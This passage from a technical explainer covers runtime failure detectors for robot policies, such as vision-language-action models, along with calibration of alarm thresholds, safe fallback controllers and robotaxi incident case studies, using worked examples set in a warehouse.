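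With the unfamiliar boxes, this check detected 99% of failures and raised a false alarm in 7% of successful runs. It can't detect a policy that fails consistently, for example by stalling or confidently putting an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, it detected only 44% of all failures.

Sentinel therefore also sends video to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot is making progress. With both checks, it found 93% of those failures, but false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. The model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough to catch a stalled robot. When a real robot had to push a chair into place, Sentinel detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

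Other teams have had less success with the consistency check on VLAs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the check scored between 0.49 and 0.67. Comparing it with the best methods in the test is somewhat unfair, because they learned from failed runs and the check does not. Still, these scores give little reason to expect Sentinel's results with diffusion policies to carry over to VLAs.

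### Reading failure from inside a VLA

*SAFE* builds on the finding that a VLA's internal features look similar when it is failing, whatever the task. In one run, the features moved into the region shared by failures when the robot dropped a pot. SAFE is a small network that reads the features just before the VLA turns them into an action. One version scores each step from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores over the run. It is trained on successful and failed runs, with one label per run. Its average AUROC was 81.4% on seen tasks and 78.0% on unseen ones, a much smaller drop than for the Mahalanobis distance.

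If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, labelling the whole run a failure makes training treat the good grasp as part of the failure. Hide-and-Seek, the detector from Park and colleagues, uses the same whole-run labels, but is trained so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one. Training then finds the steepest rise within the failed run and pushes the scores after that point above those before it. The detector takes about a millisecond per step, while an 8-billion-parameter VLM doing the same job took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate.

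The table gives balanced accuracy on tasks used in training (seen) and on tasks held back (unseen).

| Policy and test | Hide-and-Seek, seen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen | SAFE, seen | SAFE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 simulator | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.823 | 0.775 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 simulator | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.870 | 0.801 |
| π0.5, VLABench simulator | 0.856 | 0.713 | 0.788 | 0.641 |
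| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.992 | 0.797 |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 0.968 | 0.972 | 0.784 | 0.878 |

Hide-and-Seek scored 14 points lower on unseen VLABench tasks than on seen ones and 5 points lower on unseen cube tasks, but in the other three tests it did about equally well on seen and unseen tasks. How well a detector transfers therefore seems to depend on which tasks the engineers hold back, so one good result on unseen tasks is weak evidence that the detector will do well on others.

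The scores are also averages over three thresholds, which Park and colleagues set to allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. At a 20% false-alarm rate, a balanced accuracy of 0.713 means that the detector finds about 63% of failures, compared with 91% at the seen-task score of 0.856. Few warehouses would accept a robot that stops needlessly in one of every five successful runs, and the averages don't show how many failures the detector would find at a threshold that allows fewer false alarms.

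The paper's other two metrics also need careful interpretation. Weighted accuracy counts successes and failures in proportion to how often they occur. Since π0 succeeded in 84% of its runs, a monitor that never raised an alarm would score about 0.84. Time-weighted accuracy gives less credit for late alarms. It was only 0.608 on the unseen VLABench tasks.

These detectors all learn to predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will cause harm. If the robot pulls the crate out from under the heavier box and delivers it, the run counts as a success unless someone labels it otherwise. Better labels may not be enough, because the policies in EnvTrap mostly acted the same in safe and hazardous layouts, so their plans would look consistent until the accident. A detector that reads the policy's internal features can help only if those features represent the box.

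### Predicting the result of the next action

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk both now and after the robot's next move, because a scene can look normal until the robot acts. A detector condenses the current camera images into a short list of numbers and converts the list into a risk score. A predictor takes the same list and the policy's proposed actions, and estimates what the list will be once the robot has carried them out. The detector's scoring stage then scores this predicted list. The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its own threshold.

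The team tested whether the predictor uses the proposed actions by swapping them for actions from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. When the team retrained it with the actions set to zero, its balanced accuracy was 0.603.

Across four simulated settings, ReAP's full monitor had an average balanced accuracy of 0.800 and raised its first alarm about 40% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%. On OpenVLA, an earlier monitor called FIPER was more accurate (0.808 compared with 0.770) but raised its first alarm much later, at 81% of the run compared with 33%. On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.713 for folding cloth, 0.800 for picking up cubes and 0.900 for stacking plates. The alarms did not affect the robot in these tests, so the results don't measure how many failures a timely stop would have prevented.

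The detector and predictor are fast. On a data-centre graphics card, the detector took 10 milliseconds and the predictor added 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67. Sentinel's consistency check took 224 milliseconds in total because the policy had to generate many plans.

Comparisons between these papers are less reliable than comparisons within each one. Liu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.687 for SAFE with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, whereas Park and colleagues had found 0.775 to 0.823. Each team also reported its own method as the best overall.

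### Unexpected readings in a humanoid's joints

A humanoid can fall over in well under a second, so its monitor has to keep up with its motor control. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for the Unitree G1 humanoid that checks the robot's own sensors, such as its joint readings, 50 times a second. A network trained on simulations of normal movement outputs an expected value μ and a standard deviation σ for each sensor value. For walking, it predicts the new value from the previous readings and action. For the other tasks, it reconstructs the current value from a compressed summary of recent readings, and the reconstruction is poor when the movement is unfamiliar.

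The monitor scores each measured value x by how unlikely it was:

ℓ = ½ log(2πσ²) + (x − μ)² / 2σ²

Suppose a knee joint is 0.1 radians from its expected angle. The second term is 12.5 if σ is 0.02, but only 0.5 if σ is 0.1 because the joint normally varies a lot. RAPT raises an alarm if any single score exceeds the highest seen in normal running by five standard deviations, or if the average of all scores exceeds its highest value in normal running by three. Checking each sensor value separately matters because a fault often affects only a few, and an average over the whole body hides it.

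In simulation, with false alarms in 0.5% of normal runs, RAPT detected 72% of faults, compared with 38% for the next best method. On the real robot, it detected 56 of 63 abnormal runs, including pushes, extra loads and motor failures, and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. With so few normal runs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 30%, so the hardware test can't confirm the 0.5% rate. The false alarm came in a demanding 10-minute run, while the team had set the thresholds from three one-minute runs. Longer runs contain more events that are rare but harmless.

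### How rare events multiply false alarms

Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of checks when there is no danger. At 36,000 checks an hour, that is about 36 false alarms an hour. If a real danger occurs once in ten hours, there are about 360 false alarms for each real one. Even if the monitor caught every danger, only about one in 361 alarms would be real, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

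Requiring several alarms in a row before stopping greatly reduces false stops if errors on successive checks are independent. The probability of two false alarms in a row is then 0.001², or one in a million. But successive frames often share an error, as with the near-identical views in FOCUS. Suppose each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing on the next check. The 36 false alarms an hour then come in about 7.2 bursts, averaging five checks each. The table shows how often the robot would stop unnecessarily under each assumption. The last column shows how much closer the robot and a person walking towards it get during the added delay, at their combined speed of 3.1 m/s.

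| Alarms required in a row | False stops if independent | False stops if 80% continue | Added delay (s) | Gap closed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 an hour | 7.2 an hour | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 28 hours | 5.8 an hour | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 in about 3 years | 4.6 an hour | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Practically none | 2.9 an hour | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | Practically none | 1.0 an hour | 0.9 | 2.8 |

When errors are correlated, requiring ten alarms in a row before stopping still leaves about ten false stops per real event, and the robot needs 2.8 m more warning distance. The rule also makes the robot miss more real dangers, because one failed check during a danger restarts the count. A second sensor with different weaknesses usually confirms an alarm better than more frames from the same camera. Engineers can measure how persistent false alarms are by recording a few hours of normal work and counting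 the bursts.

### Setting a threshold from 50 normal runs

Conformal calibration sets a threshold for whole runs, so it doesn't need successive checks to be independent. Suppose the engineer has 50 normal runs that played no part in training the monitor, and wants false alarms in at most 5% of future normal runs:

1. Record the highest score in each of the 50 runs.
2. Sort these 50 scores from smallest to largest.
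3. Compute the rank ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of runs, α is the target and the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈48.45⌉ = 49.
4. Use the 49th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a score exceeds it.

This works because a new normal run's score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when ranked with the other 50. The run causes a false alarm only if its score lands in the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution. If the robot makes ten trips an hour, it will stop needlessly about four times in ten hours, compared with 360 false alarms in the earlier example.

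The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the engineer might have collected. A particular set may contain unusually smooth runs. A threshold computed from 50 runs has about a 28% chance of having a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and about a 3% chance of having one above 10%. More runs narrow this spread.

Stricter false-alarm targets also require more data. A 5% target requires at least 19 normal runs, a 1% target 99 and a 0.5% target 199. Agia had only 10 for the chair-pushing robot, so the lowest rate that could be guaranteed was 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Munn and colleagues chose their simpler rule partly because a humanoid needs thresholds for many sensor values. If 100 values share a 0.5% target equally, each needs a target of 0.005% and the engineer needs 19,999 normal runs, unless the values are combined into a single score.

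When a robot has several monitors and any one of them can stop it, the monitors also have to share one overall false-alarm target. Two monitors with a 5% target each can together raise false alarms in up to 10% of normal runs. ReAP calibrates its detector and its predictor separately to the same target, so its combined false-alarm rate can exceed that target.

Scores often rise and fall in a regular pattern during a task. For example, a grasp may always score higher than driving. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek therefore use a version of the method with a separate threshold for each moment of the run. This version suits tasks that follow a similar schedule each time, but if a robot waits two minutes for a forklift, its scores will then be compared with thresholds meant for a later part of the task.

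### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration on normal runs limits only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies the guarantee, so the engineer has to measure missed failures separately, on runs that contain real failures.

It also assumes that the calibration runs and the future normal runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the warehouse installs new lamps, seals the floor or updates the policy, normal scores may rise, and the old threshold would then produce more false alarms. In Agia's box-closing tests, with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms, the three monitors that compared observations raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of successful runs with ordinary boxes and in 100% of those with unfamiliar ones. The consistency check's rate rose only from 6% to 7%. A score that depends little on how the scene looks will keep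 its false-alarm rate better after a change, though no theorem guarantees it.

Hodge and colleagues point out that developers often assume data will have the same distribution in training, testing and at run time, but this assumption fails once a system leaves a controlled environment. Guarantees are therefore least secure for the robots that most need a monitor for unexpected changes. SAFE sets its thresholds from successful runs on seen tasks, so its guarantee doesn't formally cover the unseen tasks on which the paper tests it. The label-free calibration in FOCUS has a similar weakness because it replays a single visit.

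Operators can at least check whether the threshold still fits. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, five or more false alarms in 20 normal trips would occur only about 0.3% of the time. Warehouse operators who see this many should have someone review the alarms, then collect new normal runs and recalibrate. Without the review, recalibration may cause the monitor to treat a real fault as normal.

### Adding up small deviations

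Some failures, such as a worn wheel, may make every score slightly higher than usual without ever producing one high score. Sentinel can detect these failures because it adds up the scores over a run, but its total can only grow. If normal checks score 1.0 on average and a normal run has 200 checks, the total is about 200. With a threshold of 220, a run that takes 250 checks because the aisle is busy will total about 250 and raise a false alarm.

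A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, long used in factory quality control, corrects for this by subtracting an allowance at each step:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − b)

Here x_t is the latest score, b is the allowance and S_t is the running sum, which never falls below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold H. A common choice for b is halfway between the normal average and the smallest increased average worth detecting. If the normal average is 1.0 and an increase to 1.5 matters, b is 1.25.

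With H set to 1, a steady normal score of 1.0 keeps the sum at zero, however long the trip lasts. A shift to 1.5 adds 0.25 per check, so the sum passes 1 and triggers the alarm on the fifth check, half a second after the shift. A jump to 3.0 adds 1.75 and triggers the alarm on the first check. A rule that required five high scores in a row would have taken half a second to detect either change.

Real scores vary around their average, and a reflection that lasts a second can push the sum up just as a fault does. The standard formulas for choosing H usually assume independent scores. It is safer to compute the highest value of S_t in each of the 50 normal runs and apply conformal calibration to those values.

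### Weighing misses against false alarms

Suppose an engineer is comparing two alarm thresholds for a robot whose policy fails on 2 trips in 1,000. The stricter threshold gives false alarms on 1% of normal trips and detects half of the failures. The more sensitive one gives false alarms on 5% of normal trips and detects 80% of the failures. Over 1,000 trips, the sensitive threshold causes about 40 more needless stops and catches 0.6 more failures on average, or about 67 extra stops for each extra failure caught. It is worth using if missing a failure is worse than making about 67 needless stops.

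If the monitor's output is a true probability p of harm, the rule is simpler. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The robot should raise an alarm when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a failure is 10,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should stop even when the probability of failure is 0.01%. But most monitor scores aren't probabilities. A SAFE score of 0.2 can be read as a 20% chance of failure only if someone has checked that about a fifth of runs with that score fail.

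The harm from a false or missed alarm also depends on how the robot responds to alarms. Slowing down is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, so a robot can slow down on weak evidence and stop on stronger evidence. Uber's test car in Tempe instead delayed braking for one second.

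## Turning an alarm into a safe action

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, detected floodwater it might not be able to cross, but it slowed down and drove in instead of stopping. Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road. The speed limit there was 40 mph, and the filing doesn't give the car's speed. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle. It is also a good first step for deep water, provided the car uses the extra time to judge the depth and stops at the edge if it can't tell how deep the water is.

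On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and changes to their maps. This interim remedy narrows the operational design domain (ODD) but does not change how the cars respond to water. On 11 May, the regulator, NHTSA, wrote in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not yet supplied the final remedy, and required an amended report. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still mentioned only the tighter weather limits and the further software safeguards Waymo had said it was working on.

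Restricting driving based on weather warnings works only if the warning comes before the flooding. In Atlanta on 20 May, the official flash flood advisory came after the flooding had begun. A newspaper videographer's Waymo got stuck three times that day, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The first time, the car was pulling over for safety into a flooded church car park. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

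San Francisco had the opposite problem on 18 November, when the mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stranded on flooded streets, some of them blocking traffic, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane. Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms. Suspending service keeps cars from driving into water or stopping in it, but it also leaves passengers without rides.

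### Missed signs and wrongly ranked hazards

Waymo's June 2026 construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes two failures that need different repairs. In one, cars in Phoenix did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. A better sign detector or an up-to-date list of closures could have prevented this detection failure.

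In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo attributes this to software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone, so it is unclear how many of the cars had detected it. A better cone detector would not have helped any car that had detected the cones but ranked them below another hazard.

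The new software was meant to improve recognition and ranking. It also slowed the car whenever it detected a possible construction zone, so that even weak evidence would produce a mild response. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, one passenger said that his car had sped up in May as it passed construction signs and flashing lights. Speeding up increases a car's stopping distance.

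All driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California banned Waymo from its freeways within a week. The public accounts don't show whether the cars on Route 101 failed to detect the closure or detected it but ranked it wrongly, and an engineer would need to know that before changing the software again.

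### What a robot can do after an alarm

A warehouse robot has much the same choices as a robotaxi. None of them is safe in every situation.

| Response | When it is safe | When it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The robot can still stop before the hazard and uses the time to look again | The hazard is harmful at any speed, such as deep water or a hole |
| Stop | Nothing is about to hit the robot, and it blocks nobody | It is on a crossing, in front of a fire door or in rising water, or its arm is holding an unstable load |
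| Retreat | Its sensors cover the way back, and the way is clear | Someone has walked up behind it, or something is caught underneath it |
| Replan | The robot knows its position and has time to check the new route | The alarm concerns the map or the robot's position |
| Ask a person | It can wait safely, and the person can see what matters | The danger is seconds away, the link is down, or many robots ask at once |

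These responses often work best together. If the robot detects what may be a sheet of plastic wrap 6 m away, it can slow down, take another image and then drive round the sheet. The combination fails if the robot slows down and then carries on, as the car in San Antonio did.

### When pulling over or stopping causes harm

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, according to the engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers.

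Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor collision because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. According to Cruise's recall filing of November 2023, the software mistook the impact for a side collision, so it directed the car to leave the lane instead of staying put. Exponent found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. The recall update made the cars remain stationary after this kind of collision.

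A robot that has touched something needs positive evidence that nothing is under it or caught on it before it moves again. An empty list of detections isn't enough, because a person under the chassis may be out of view of every camera or in a pose the detector doesn't recognize.

Stopping can cause trouble when a whole fleet does it, as happened during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. In a blog post a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation step out of caution when its service was smaller, and that it would give the cars information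 about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

Suppose a warehouse has 50 robots that each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes two minutes to handle. Two people can barely keep up with those 100 minutes of work an hour. If the lights fail and all 50 robots ask within a minute or two, the last robot waits about 50 minutes. Staffing for the average hour doesn't cover an event that affects every robot at once, so each robot also needs a safe default for when nobody answers, such as driving slowly to the nearest empty bay.

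### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

Engineers can't prove that a vision-language-action model (VLA) with billions of parameters will always choose a safe command, but a short program that only brakes is much easier to verify. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes an arrangement called Simplex that combines a complex controller with a simple one. Aviation engineers call this and related designs runtime assurance.

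For the warehouse robot, it would work like this:

1. The complex policy proposes a command.
2. A decision module works out every state the robot could be in by the next check if it accepts the command.
3. If the simple controller could still bring the robot to safety from all of those states, the module passes the command on.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

At 1.5 m/s, the robot needs about 2.2 m to stop for a pallet. It travels another 0.15 m in the 0.1 seconds between checks, so the simple controller has to take over at about 2.3 m if the speed stays constant. If the policy could accelerate at 1 m/s² between checks, the robot would reach 1.6 m/s and the takeover distance would rise to about 2.5 m. The module should assume the worst command the policy could give, because nobody has proved anything about the policy.

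The simple controller also has to suit the task. When the robot is standing in front of the crate with its gripper closed, the controller might hold the arm still, since braking doesn't help. The module has to switch to this controller before the robot starts pulling, because an arm that stops halfway may leave the heavier box balanced on an edge.

### Checking what the robot can still reach

Step 2 is an example of reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach under stated limits. The robot can also use this analysis to check whether a fallback is available.

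Suppose the robot needs to reverse into an empty bay 3 m behind it. At 0.5 m/s, this takes 6.5 seconds, including half a second to react. A forklift 15 m from the bay could arrive in 7.5 seconds if its top speed is 2 m/s, which leaves the robot a second to spare. If the forklift can do 2.5 m/s, it could arrive in 6 seconds, and the robot should choose another action. Whether reversing is safe therefore depends on the speed limit in the ODD and on whether drivers keep to it.

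Engineers can also work backwards from collisions. A program marks every state in which the robot is touching an obstacle, then marks every state from which all available commands lead into a marked one, and repeats the second step until there are no new states to mark. From any unmarked state, at least one command keeps the robot safe. The number of states makes this difficult. With 50 values for each quantity, a robot described by three quantities, such as two coordinates and a heading, has 125,000 states, and one described by six has more than 15 billion. Engineers therefore usually compute the marked states in advance for a simplified model of the robot.

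### Limiting each command with a barrier function

With Simplex, control passes from one controller to the other in a single step. A control barrier function instead corrects the policy's command a little at a time, as the danger gets closer. The engineer defines a quantity h that is zero or positive whenever the robot is safe. For a stationary pallet,

h = x − m − v² / 2a

where x is the distance to the pallet, m the margin, v the robot's speed and a its braking deceleration. In words, h is the distance left over if the robot brakes now. The robot stays safe if every command satisfies

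dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive number chosen by the engineer. When h is large, it may shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, it has to shrink more and more slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

If u is the robot's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − v × u / a. Putting this into the inequality gives an upper limit on u:

u ≤ a × (γ × h / v − 1)

With v = 1.5 m/s, a = 1 m/s², m = 0.3 m and γ = 1 per second, the limits are as follows.

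| Distance to the pallet (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted u (m/s²) | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.58 | 1.38 | It may speed up |
| 2.93 | 1.5 | 0 | It may hold its speed |
| 2.5 | 1.08 | −0.28 | It has to brake gently |
| 1.43 | 0 | −1.0 | It has to brake fully |

At each step, the filter passes on the permitted command closest to the policy's own, so it usually leaves a sensible policy's commands unchanged. A larger γ lets the robot keep its speed for longer but then makes it brake harder.

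The example leaves out reaction time. If the brakes take half a second to act, the robot covers another 0.75 m before it starts to slow. Adding that distance to the margin is a simple precaution, and gentle braking then begins at about 3.7 m and full braking at about 2.2 m. Safety around people needs a different definition, because someone who keeps walking towards a stationary robot will reach it whatever the robot does. Designers can define h so that it falls below zero only if contact would happen while the robot is still moving.

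### Keeping options open while a language model answers

A barrier function needs a known obstacle and the distance to it, so it doesn't help when the robot detects something odd and needs a slower model to work out what it means. By the time the slower model finishes, the robot may no longer be able to carry out the best fallback.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, the 2024 paper whose general arrangement of monitor and recovery set appeared earlier, deals with this delay directly. Its system, AESOP, has a fast stage and a slow one:

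1. A small language model turns a description of the current observation into a vector. AESOP compares the vector with stored ones from normal operation, and the anomaly score is high if even the closest match is poor.
2. If the score passes a threshold set on normal data, AESOP raises an alarm and queries a larger language model.
3. The larger model decides whether the anomaly matters. It chooses between carrying on and one of several recovery sets that engineers have defined in advance.
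4. Until the answer arrives, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach every recovery set.

Step 4 relies on model predictive control, a method in which the robot plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. AESOP computes one plan for each recovery set and requires all the plans to begin with the same commands:

u₁(k) = u₂(k) = … = uₙ(k) for k = 0, …, K − 1

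Here uᵢ(k) is the command at step k of the plan for recovery set i. The engineer chooses K so that K steps last at least as long as the maximum time the system allows for an answer. The robot can then begin to act before it knows which recovery it will need.

In the warehouse, suppose the robot detects something odd 6 m ahead, a side aisle branches off after 3.5 m, and the language model may need 3 seconds to respond. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would travel 4.5 m in that time and pass the aisle. If it slows to 0.8 m/s at 1 m/s², it travels only about 2.6 m, ignoring any lag in the brakes. That leaves it about 0.9 m short of the aisle, where it can still stop, turn into the aisle or carry on. If the model may take 10 seconds, the robot has to slow almost to a standstill to keep these options.

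In the paper's tests, the fast stage detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned about each observation, even when it used much smaller language models. Detection at this stage matters because the slow stage runs only if the fast one raises an alarm. If the fast stage classified a stacked crate as normal, the slow stage's larger model would never assess it.

### Preparing fallback plans before the alarm

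AESOP can choose only from recoveries its engineers thought of. FORTRESS, a later system from a team with several of the same researchers, removes that restriction (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, 2025).

FORTRESS does its slow reasoning before any alarm, while the robot is working normally. Models that handle images and text look for places the robot could retreat to and list what could go wrong, such as coming too close to a fire. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system compares the robot's surroundings with the list of possible failures, marks the dangerous regions, and computes a path to a retreat that the robot can physically follow without entering those regions.

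FORTRESS judged safety more accurately than slow reasoning models queried on the spot, both on synthetic scenes and on recordings from ANYmal, a four-legged robot. It also made fallback plans safer and more likely to succeed in simulation and on a real quadrotor in an urban navigation task.

A list of retreats prepared in advance may be out of date when the robot needs it. If the system updates the list every 10 seconds, a bay that was empty at the last update may hold a pallet by the time of the alarm, so the robot should check the bay with its live sensors on the way. A retreat can itself be dangerous, as it was for the car that pulled over into a flooded car park in Atlanta.

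A robot that uses HD-Guard, the pair of fast and slow models described earlier, would also need something like AESOP's shared first commands, so that it can still reach safety after the average delay of 3.1 seconds.

### What a guarantee depends on

Simplex, reachability analysis and barrier functions can all be backed by mathematical proofs of safety. These proofs depend on assumptions about what the sensors detect, how well the brakes work and how fast other things move. If one of these assumptions is false, the robot can cause an accident even though the proof is valid.

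Suppose the depth camera overestimates the distance to the pallet by 0.5 m. The robot plans to stop 0.3 m short of the pallet's estimated position. That stopping point is 0.2 m past the pallet's real front, so the robot hits the pallet at up to about 0.6 m/s. A slippery floor can also cause a collision. If the robot begins full braking 1.43 m from the pallet but slows at only half the expected rate, it hits the pallet at about 0.9 m/s.

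Engineers can account for known errors of this kind in the calculation. If the depth error is never more than 0.5 m at the relevant range, they subtract 0.5 m from every reading, and the proof holds again. The robot can also measure its deceleration at every stop and lower its top speed when the floor gets slippery.

It is harder to allow for an object that the sensors miss completely. If the robot doesn't detect the plastic wrap, the filter has no distance to put into h and permits full speed. If the camera misses the wrap on one trip in 20, even a rigorous proof for the braking controller can't make the robot stop on those trips. A proof also wouldn't have helped much in the Cruise crash, where the software chose the wrong manoeuvre because it had misjudged the collision.

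The guarantees are still useful because the complex policy can't cause a collision as long as their assumptions hold. The team can then test a few measurable quantities, such as detection distance, depth error and deceleration, instead of every decision a VLA might make. The guarantees are most useful for solid obstacles on a floor with known grip. They help little with the heavier box on the crate until the robot can reliably detect what is resting on what.

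### A decision rule for the warehouse robot

The robot can choose its response by comparing expected costs. Let p be the probability that carrying on would cause harm. Suppose a needless slowdown costs 0.1 units, a stop costs 1 and an accident costs 1,000. With plenty of distance left, slowing down prevents 90% of accidents, because the robot gets a better look and can still stop. Stopping prevents 99%. The expected costs are then:

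- Carry on: 1,000 × p
- Slow down: 0.1 + 100 × p
- Stop: 1 + 10 × p

Slowing down is better than carrying on when p exceeds about 0.01%, and stopping is better than slowing down when p exceeds 1%. The table shows how these thresholds change with the distance left and where the robot would stop.

| Situation | Slow down above | Stop above |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of distance, harmless place to stop | 0.01% | 1% |
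| Little distance, so slowing prevents only 20% of accidents | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Plenty of distance, but stopping blocks a fire door and costs 10 | 0.01% | 11% |

When little distance is left, the robot should slow down only for a very narrow range of evidence, because it won't get another chance to look. In front of the fire door, it should slow down for a wide range of evidence and try to get past the door before stopping. The loss values used here are invented, and an operator would have to supply real ones, along with calibrated probabilities.

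A complete rule could run as follows after every alarm:

1. If the robot has touched something, or something may be underneath it, it holds still and calls a worker.
2. It rules out every response that isn't available. For example, it rules out a retreat if its sensors don't cover the way back.
3. It picks the remaining response with the lowest expected cost.
4. If it is waiting for a model or a person, it brakes before it reaches the last point from which it can stop safely.

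On an ordinary trip, the rule gives different answers for different changes. If the camera picks up a faint glare 6 m ahead and p is 0.5%, the robot slows down. At 3 m, p has risen to 4% because the edges of a plastic sheet are now visible, so the robot stops, or drives round the sheet if the aisle is wide enough. If a person is walking towards the robot, there is no time to check again, so it brakes at once. At the crate, waiting does little harm, so even weak evidence that something is resting on the crate is enough reason for the robot to keep its arm still and ask a worker.

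### When alarms conflict

Two alarms can require conflicting responses. Suppose a robot's acceleration u must satisfy u ≤ −0.28 m/s² to avoid hitting a pallet 2.5 m ahead, but u ≥ −0.1 m/s² to avoid being hit by a forklift close behind. No acceleration satisfies both limits. If the engineers have not planned for this, the software may return an error or keep applying the last command, and both are dangerous.

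When a robot faces several alarms at once, it is better to treat each one as a limit on speed or position than to rank the hazards in a fixed order. Waymo's construction recall shows the risk of a fixed ranking. A rule that puts other freeway hazards above cones may be right when the other hazard is a stationary truck but wrong when the lane behind the cones is full of workers. The robot should first look for a movement that satisfies every limit, such as steering into an empty bay. If none exists, it should compare the likely harm of its options. With a forklift behind it and a pallet ahead, it would usually brake as hard as the forklift allows and accept a slow bump against the pallet, but not if the obstacle ahead were a person.

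Sensors can also disagree about whether a hazard exists. If the camera detects clear plastic wrap on the floor but the LiDAR detects nothing, the robot should keep the camera's alarm rather than average the two readings. LiDAR is known to be poor at detecting clear plastic, so its reading is weak evidence that the floor is empty.

### Returning to normal and restarting

A robot can also leave its fallback too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then started moving again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

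If the same threshold starts and ends the fallback, a score that hovers around it makes the robot stop and start several times a second. Engineers therefore set a lower threshold for resuming normal operation. The warehouse robot might stop when p exceeds 1% and start moving again only after p has stayed below 0.1% for two seconds. Before moving, it should also have a clear view of the place where the hazard was. When a person steps behind a rack, the alarm may end because the camera can no longer see them, and they may step out again just as the robot starts moving.

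The operator also has to decide who may restart the robot after each kind of stop:

| Reason for the stop | Who may restart the robot | What they check first |
|---|---|---|
| Person or forklift crossed its path | The robot itself | The path has been visibly clear for two seconds |
| Unknown object or blocked aisle | Remote staff | Live images of the whole path |
| Contact, or something possibly underneath | A worker beside the robot | All sides and the space under the chassis |
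| Repeated alarms from the same monitor | An engineer | The recorded data and the cause |

Someone who presses an emergency stop needs to know that the robot will stay still while they reach underneath. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machines, releasing the button must not by itself restart the machine. Restarting must require a separate, deliberate command.

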